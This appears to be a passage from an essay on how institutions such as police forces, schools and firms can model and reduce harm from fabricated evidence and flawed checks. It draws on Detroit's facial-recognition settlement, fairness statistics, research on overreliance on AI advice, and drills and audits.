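Offenders were already choosing victims they thought nobody would believe before generative AI. In 2015 a jury in Oklahoma City convicted a police officer, Daniel Holtzclaw, of rape and other sexual offences against women he had met on duty. Prosecutors argued that he had chosen women with criminal records or drug problems because he thought nobody would believe them. Most of them spoke up only after detectives found them. The investigation intensified after he assaulted a 57-year-old woman with no criminal record, who reported him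 straight away. Someone who fabricates evidence against a woman like his other victims also depends on staff discounting her word, though she would be denying a claim rather than making one.

When a fabricator can choose the target, the average success rate understates the risk, as it does when a fraudster can pick the weakest company. If an employer's investigators reject 80% of fabricated complaints against three quarters of the workforce, but only 40% of those against the rest, a fabricator who picks a target at random succeeds 30% of the time. Picking only from the less trusted quarter raises that to 60%, and that quarter then bears all of the harm.

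A fabricator with a grudge against one person can still choose what to accuse them of. At Pikesville the principal had a union, a lawyer and colleagues who vouched for him, but the recording matched what many people feared about school leaders. So a modeller should ask which accusations staff would readily believe about a person, as well as how much they trust that person.

### Equal error rates and equal burdens

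A check that makes mistakes equally often for every group still burdens some groups more if they are checked more often. Suppose two groups each have 100,000 people, and in a year police run 300 searches for members of the first who are not on file and 900 for such members of the second. If 2% of searches list a wrong face in both groups, the first group bears 6 errors and the second 18. To bring the second group down to 6, police would have to cut its error rate to 0.67%, for example by setting a higher threshold for that group alone. They would then miss more of its offenders, and openly treating people differently by race would probably be illegal in Britain and the United States.

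A second conflict arises even when exposure is equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction With Disparate Impact*, showed that for any check

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

where *p* is the share of the group that is guilty, *v* the share of flagged people who are guilty and *m* the share of guilty people whom the check misses. If *p* differs between two groups, no imperfect check can have the same *v*, the same *m* and the same false positive rate for both.

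Suppose 10% of the accused in one group are guilty and 20% in another. If 80% of flags are correct in both groups, and the check misses 20% of the guilty in both, it wrongly flags 2.2% of innocent people in the first group and 5% in the second. Innocent people in the second group can justly complain that they are more than twice as likely to be flagged. If the institution lowers the second group's false positive rate to 2.2% and leaves the miss rate alone, 20% of flags in the first group will be wrong but only 10% in the second. Flagged people in the first group can then justly complain, because staff who treat all flags alike will overestimate how reliable theirs are.

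Statistics can't settle which complaint matters more, so anyone writing a threat model should state which measure they chose to equalise. The figures for *p* also need checking, because if police search for members of one group more often, or schools write up its misbehaviour more readily, the records will show more guilt in that group whether or not there is more.

These conflicts are about where to set the check. Institutions can also reduce the chance that staff act on an error and the time they take to correct it. These are the other two factors in the burden, and both can fall for everybody without a choice between groups. In the essay example, if teachers cleared every wrongly punished pupil within a day, the lost days would drop from 15 to 3 in one group and from 90 to 9 in the other, with the same detector and false flags.

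## Designing checks that staff will carry out, and testing them

A teacher can clear a wrongly punished pupil within a day only if somebody has the time and a reason to reopen the case. The table compares five kinds of mitigation, which differ in how much work they require of busy people.

| Mitigation | What a busy person has to do | How it tends to fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning or training | Remember it and decide to check | They stop noticing it | Little money, some staff time |
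| Written rule | Know it and follow it unwatched | They skip it, or count a weak check as enough | Drafting and audits |
| Step the system will not let staff skip | Do the step properly | They type anything that gets them past it | Delay in every case, mostly genuine ones |
| Second decision-maker who has not seen the first result | Judge the case afresh | Somebody tells them the first answer | Another person's time |
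| Reversible first action | Choose a pause and end it on time | The pause drags on | Disruption for the innocent as well |

### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to issue, so institutions tend to start with them. American police departments commonly warn officers that a facial recognition match is only a lead. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, describes how little this did to prevent the known wrongful arrests. Louisiana police relied on a match alone, although their agency had agreed by contract that officers must do more research. An Indiana detective obtained a warrant by writing that he or she had used the software "to positively identify" the suspect. Wessler is a lawyer at the ACLU, which campaigns for bans on the technology. These cases are also all failures, so they can't show how many officers heeded the warning.

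Experiments give similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) compared 18 studies of how people use AI systems, most of which exposed them to wrong answers. It separates doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, because a person can doubt an answer and still use it. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a randomised trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Another trial gave 400 people AI advice on logic and estimation questions. A standing disclaimer reduced reliance on wrong advice in some conditions, but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. Staff who only become more suspicious will likewise reject genuine reports along with fakes.

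More specific help worked better. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking quicker, and descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors. Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. However, few of the studies measured whether people checked anything, and none took place in a police force or a school office.

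*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that participants relied too much on a chatbot even though they could search the web. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. If frontline staff are similar, a warning will mostly prompt the people who would have checked anyway. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that users take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

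Training seems to have a small effect too. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports an eight-month study that sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Trained employees failed the tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. A modeller should assume that a general warning or a yearly course reduces failures by a few percentage points at most, unless the institution has measured a larger effect.

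### Detroit's stronger rule

A written rule can fail because it leaves staff to decide what counts as following it. Detroit's 2019 policy on facial recognition required further investigation after a match, and a line-up seemed to qualify. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the department says the policy it wrote after Robert Williams's arrest already included three independent sign-offs. Yet in February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, after detectives again went from a match to a line-up. The police chief, James White, admitted that this sequence can taint the line-up, and ordered changes.

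The city settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The terms, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), say what does not count as corroboration:

- Detectives may not arrest anyone or request a warrant on a match alone, or on a match plus a line-up. They need other independent, reliable evidence.
- They may not hold a photo line-up until a supervisor has confirmed that such evidence links the suspect to the crime.
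- The line-up may not contain the photograph that the software found. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect shows the pictures one at a time, and only to somebody who saw the culprit in person.
- Two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.
- Detectives must attach the search report to any warrant request for the person it names, and give it to prosecutors if anyone is charged.

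Several of these rules would have stopped errors in other cities. Detective Welle could not have encouraged Feldman towards Gatlin's photograph if he hadn't known which one it was, and the judge in Randal Reid's case would have learned about the software. The search report also now carries a more specific warning that any result is false if the culprit's photograph is not in the database.

Two gaps remain. First, the approval form has boxes for types of evidence, including DNA, fingerprints, phone records and "witness statements". A hurried detective could tick the last box for the line-up itself, and the ban would then depend on the commanders noticing. Second, police may receive a name from outside without being told that it came from a facial recognition match, so they wouldn't know to apply the rule about matches. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraudster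 to a mailing list, and somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition software. Police in one Maryland county learned that the name came from software, but those in two others read only that the bank had "recognized" Kimberlee Williams. Williams, a woman in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

Maryland's law is also vaguely worded. It requires "additional, independently obtained evidence", and the ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police to specify that a line-up after a match doesn't qualify. Indiana has put a protection similar to Detroit's into law.

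### How Detroit audits compliance, and what has happened since

The settlement makes breaching the policy major misconduct, for which the penalty is dismissal. The department has to log every search, send its civilian oversight board a weekly report and carry out random compliance checks. Its Civil Rights Division also had to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, but only if somebody notices a breach and files a motion.

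Use of the software has fallen sharply. BridgeDetroit, a local news outlet, reports 115 search requests in 2020, about 100 searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. In 2020, 60% of requests produced a possible match, and in 2025 only one of the nine searches produced a lead. The settlement probably isn't the only cause of the decline, because White had already ordered stricter line-ups in 2023.

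Fewer searches reduce the chance of arresting a lookalike, but they don't show that detectives follow the arrest rule when they get a match. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) records nine searches that year, none in breach of policy. Even if someone independent had checked all nine, a true violation rate as high as 28% would still produce no violations about 5% of the time (0.72⁹). The arrest rule applied to only one lead.

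The department confirmed in 2026 that it had finished the audit, but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. It has no figures on how many matches led to arrests or convictions, so nobody can calculate how many crimes went unsolved because detectives searched less. Michigan State Police argue that without the technology, investigations would take longer and cost more, and the public would be less safe. Detroit could have tested that claim by comparing how often it solved robberies before and after the change.

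### Britain's proposed watchdog

In the same month that inspectors reported that British investigators were acting on matches without making enough enquiries, the government proposed a new law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a single independent body to take over the work of existing overseers, monitor compliance and enforce standards. According to the Home Office, a legal code of practice will bind all forces, and police technology will have to pass independent tests for bias. In extreme cases the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

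William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) questions what powers the new body will have and whether it will have the resources to audit forces. The details may change, because the bill is not yet before Parliament and MPs on the Home Affairs Committee have opened an inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026).

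The government's announcement includes nothing like Detroit's ban on going straight from a match to a line-up. An injunction would also be a heavy penalty for a handful of careless arrests, so the watchdog may rarely use it. For now, a modeller should assume the plan offers no protection. Once the watchdog exists, the most useful evidence would be its own inspections of how often officers corroborate matches.

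### Steps that staff cannot skip

A computer system can block a task until somebody completes a step. Suppose a firm's payment system blocks any change of bank details, phones the supplier on the number already on file and reads out a code. The clerk can release the payment only by asking the supplier for the code. If clerks currently call suppliers half the time and stop 45 frauds out of 100, the block would raise that to nearly 90. A box labelled "I have called the supplier" would achieve much less, because the clerk can tick it without calling.

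The block fails if the number on file is wrong, if a manager can override it whenever a supplier complains, or if clerks can pay through another system. The block also delays every genuine change, so the firm needs an exception for real emergencies and a record of who uses it.

Vendors can build checks into their products for all their customers at once. Flock Safety, which sells surveillance technology to police, announced changes to its platform in August 2026 after documented abuses by some officers (Stoddard, 2026, *Flock Safety to tighten surveillance rules, audit checks following backlash*). The announcement alone is not evidence that abuse has fallen.

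Software can't tell whether staff have carried out a step that consists only of thinking. Researchers have tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people stop and think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, and frustrated staff look for ways round a step. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue, in which doctors stop paying attention to alerts because they see so many. Institutions should save forced steps for decisions that are rare or hard to undo.

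### A second person who has not seen the first answer

The best evidence for keeping the second person uninformed comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, perhaps more often than a real product's would be. The experiment didn't test a second reader, but it does show that even experts are poor at checking an answer they have already seen.

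Detroit applies this to line-ups but apparently not to the earlier comparison of faces. Another examiner and a supervisor must sign off on each lead, but the directive doesn't require them to study the candidates before learning which face the first examiner chose. Giving the second examiner the whole list of candidates, without the software's scores, and asking for a written answer would take little extra work.

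Adding a second decision-maker takes more staff time, since two people must handle every case. It also increases false alarms if either person can stop a case. If each wrongly rejects 5% of genuine reports, and their errors are independent, together they reject 9.75%. When the two disagree, the institution therefore needs to look for more evidence instead of automatically siding with the doubter. A small school may have nobody suitable, but the heads of two schools could review each other's serious cases, provided that each sees the original file and not the other's summary.

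### Reversible first actions

A reversible first action limits the harm if a judgement is wrong, whereas the other four measures are meant to improve the judgement. Staff can take such an action before they know whether the evidence is real. A school can give a teacher work away from pupils for three days, and a detective can invite a suspect to an interview before seeking a warrant. Officers detained Kimberlee Williams well over a year after the frauds that police blamed on her, so they had time to ask where she had been.

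Suppose a school receives four fabricated complaints about staff in a year and suspends each accused person for the 40 days that an inquiry takes. The staff lose 160 days of normal work in total. Suppose the school instead moves each person to duties away from pupils for three days while somebody looks for the original recording. Pupils are still protected, and if the search clears three of the four, the total falls to 3 × 3 + 40 = 49 days.

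These numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence on how these pauses work in schools or police forces. Banks already use such pauses. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

A pause can easily become a punishment. Eric Eiswert's removal from Pikesville High School was formally reversible, but he never returned as principal. A pause needs an end date, a named person who must renew or lift it, and a neutral explanation to colleagues. Even with these limits, it does little against an attacker who wants to cause disruption, because one false complaint is enough to trigger it.

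### Testing a claimed mitigation

In a drill, a tester sends staff an invented case and records what they do. An employer could tell staff that tests will happen over the next six months, without giving dates, and then send the accounts office false requests to change suppliers' bank details. The tester notes whether the clerk called to check, how long it took, what the clerk concluded and whether the manager listened. These are the four parts of the formula for what a check is worth. If clerks make the call in 24 of 40 tests, the estimated rate of calling is 60%, give or take 15 percentage points.

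Telling staff about tests in advance is fairer than surprising them, but they may check more carefully while they expect tests, so the results probably overstate how well they normally check. The tests should include genuine requests that look odd, or an office that rejects everything will get a perfect score. Managers should not punish individuals who fail, because staff would then warn one another about the tests. Testers must be able to stop a drill before it affects anyone outside. An emergency centre, for example, can practise on a training system with no link to patrol cars.

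Case files show what staff did on ordinary days, whereas a drill shows only what they can do when they expect a test. Like the Detroit audit, a review of case files should check whether there was a line-up, whether police had a separate reason for the arrest, and what independent evidence supported it. The sample should come from a list that the staff under audit didn't compile, such as the software's own log. Detroit is only required to keep its search logs for a year, so an auditor who came every two years could find half the logs since the last audit gone.

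Outside records can also help test an agency's reports. The Detroit police say their reports include searches that the state police run for them. When BridgeDetroit tried to find out how many such searches there were, the state police quoted $1,000 for the records. An auditor with both agencies' records could check whether the counts agree.

Institutions also need a record of the checks that staff skip. If a form accepts only "yes", staff who had no time will write "yes". The form should also accept "not done", with a reason such as "emergency" or "no answer", and managers should treat an honest "not done" as useful information. An auditor can compare a sample of the "yes" entries with the phone records. If staff report skipping 10% of calls but the phone records show that they skipped 40%, the form needs review.

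Comparing how staff treat different groups requires larger samples. If staff skip a check for 20% of one group and 10% of another, an auditor needs about 200 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All nine of Detroit's facial recognition searches in 2025 used images of Black males. That matters for who is harmed by errors, but nine cases can't show whether detectives corroborate matches equally well for everyone. Small institutions will have to pool their data to make these comparisons.

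An employer with 30 offices could test whether a new step causes an improvement by introducing it in 15 offices chosen at random and comparing them with the other 15 after six months. Without a comparison, a fall in fraud might only mean that fraudsters had moved on.

### Signs of too much credit

Someone reviewing a threat model can look for these signs without any new data:

- The only source for a check is a policy, a contract or a training record.
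- The model reports "no violations" without saying how many cases somebody examined, or who examined them.
- Two people who looked at the same picture count as two independent checks.
- A detector's laboratory accuracy stands in for the whole chain from the first report to the final decision.
- The check has no time limit, although the harm happens within minutes or hours.
- Every clerk, shift and office has the same failure rate, and an attacker can't choose between them.
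- The response can only reduce harm, so nobody has counted wrongful arrests or suspensions.
- The credit stays the same when the modeller assumes that the attacker knows about the check.

### Two objections

Publishing some details about the weak points of police forces, schools and firms would help attackers. Hoaxers could use a list of the features that make a dispatcher doubt a call to learn what to avoid, and naming the company with the weakest help desk would attract fraudsters. Modellers can share such details only with the institutions concerned, and publish the average for each type of institution, the method and the date.

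Secrecy also harms people. British police bodies knew for over a year that their search software was biased before the data protection regulator learned of it. Attackers can often find a weakness by trial and error, but a parent, a defence lawyer or a modeller can't. Some measures work just as well when they are public. For example, anyone can read Detroit's directive, but a thief gains little from knowing that the officer running the line-up won't know which person is the suspect.

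Stricter rules may also remove useful judgement. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, for example, needed discretion to override faulty risk scores. Getting two commanders' signatures takes time, and a dangerous suspect may hurt somebody in the meantime.

Much depends on what the rule controls. A mandatory-arrest rule compels an action, whereas Detroit's rule only forbids an arrest until detectives have evidence, and it lets them choose which evidence to look for. Where delay could lead to a death, the rule can allow an exception if the officer records a reason and somebody reviews it within a day. The number of exceptions is worth tracking. If officers use them in half of all cases, either the rule doesn't fit the work or officers are avoiding the rule, and a reviewer can find out which by reading the reasons.
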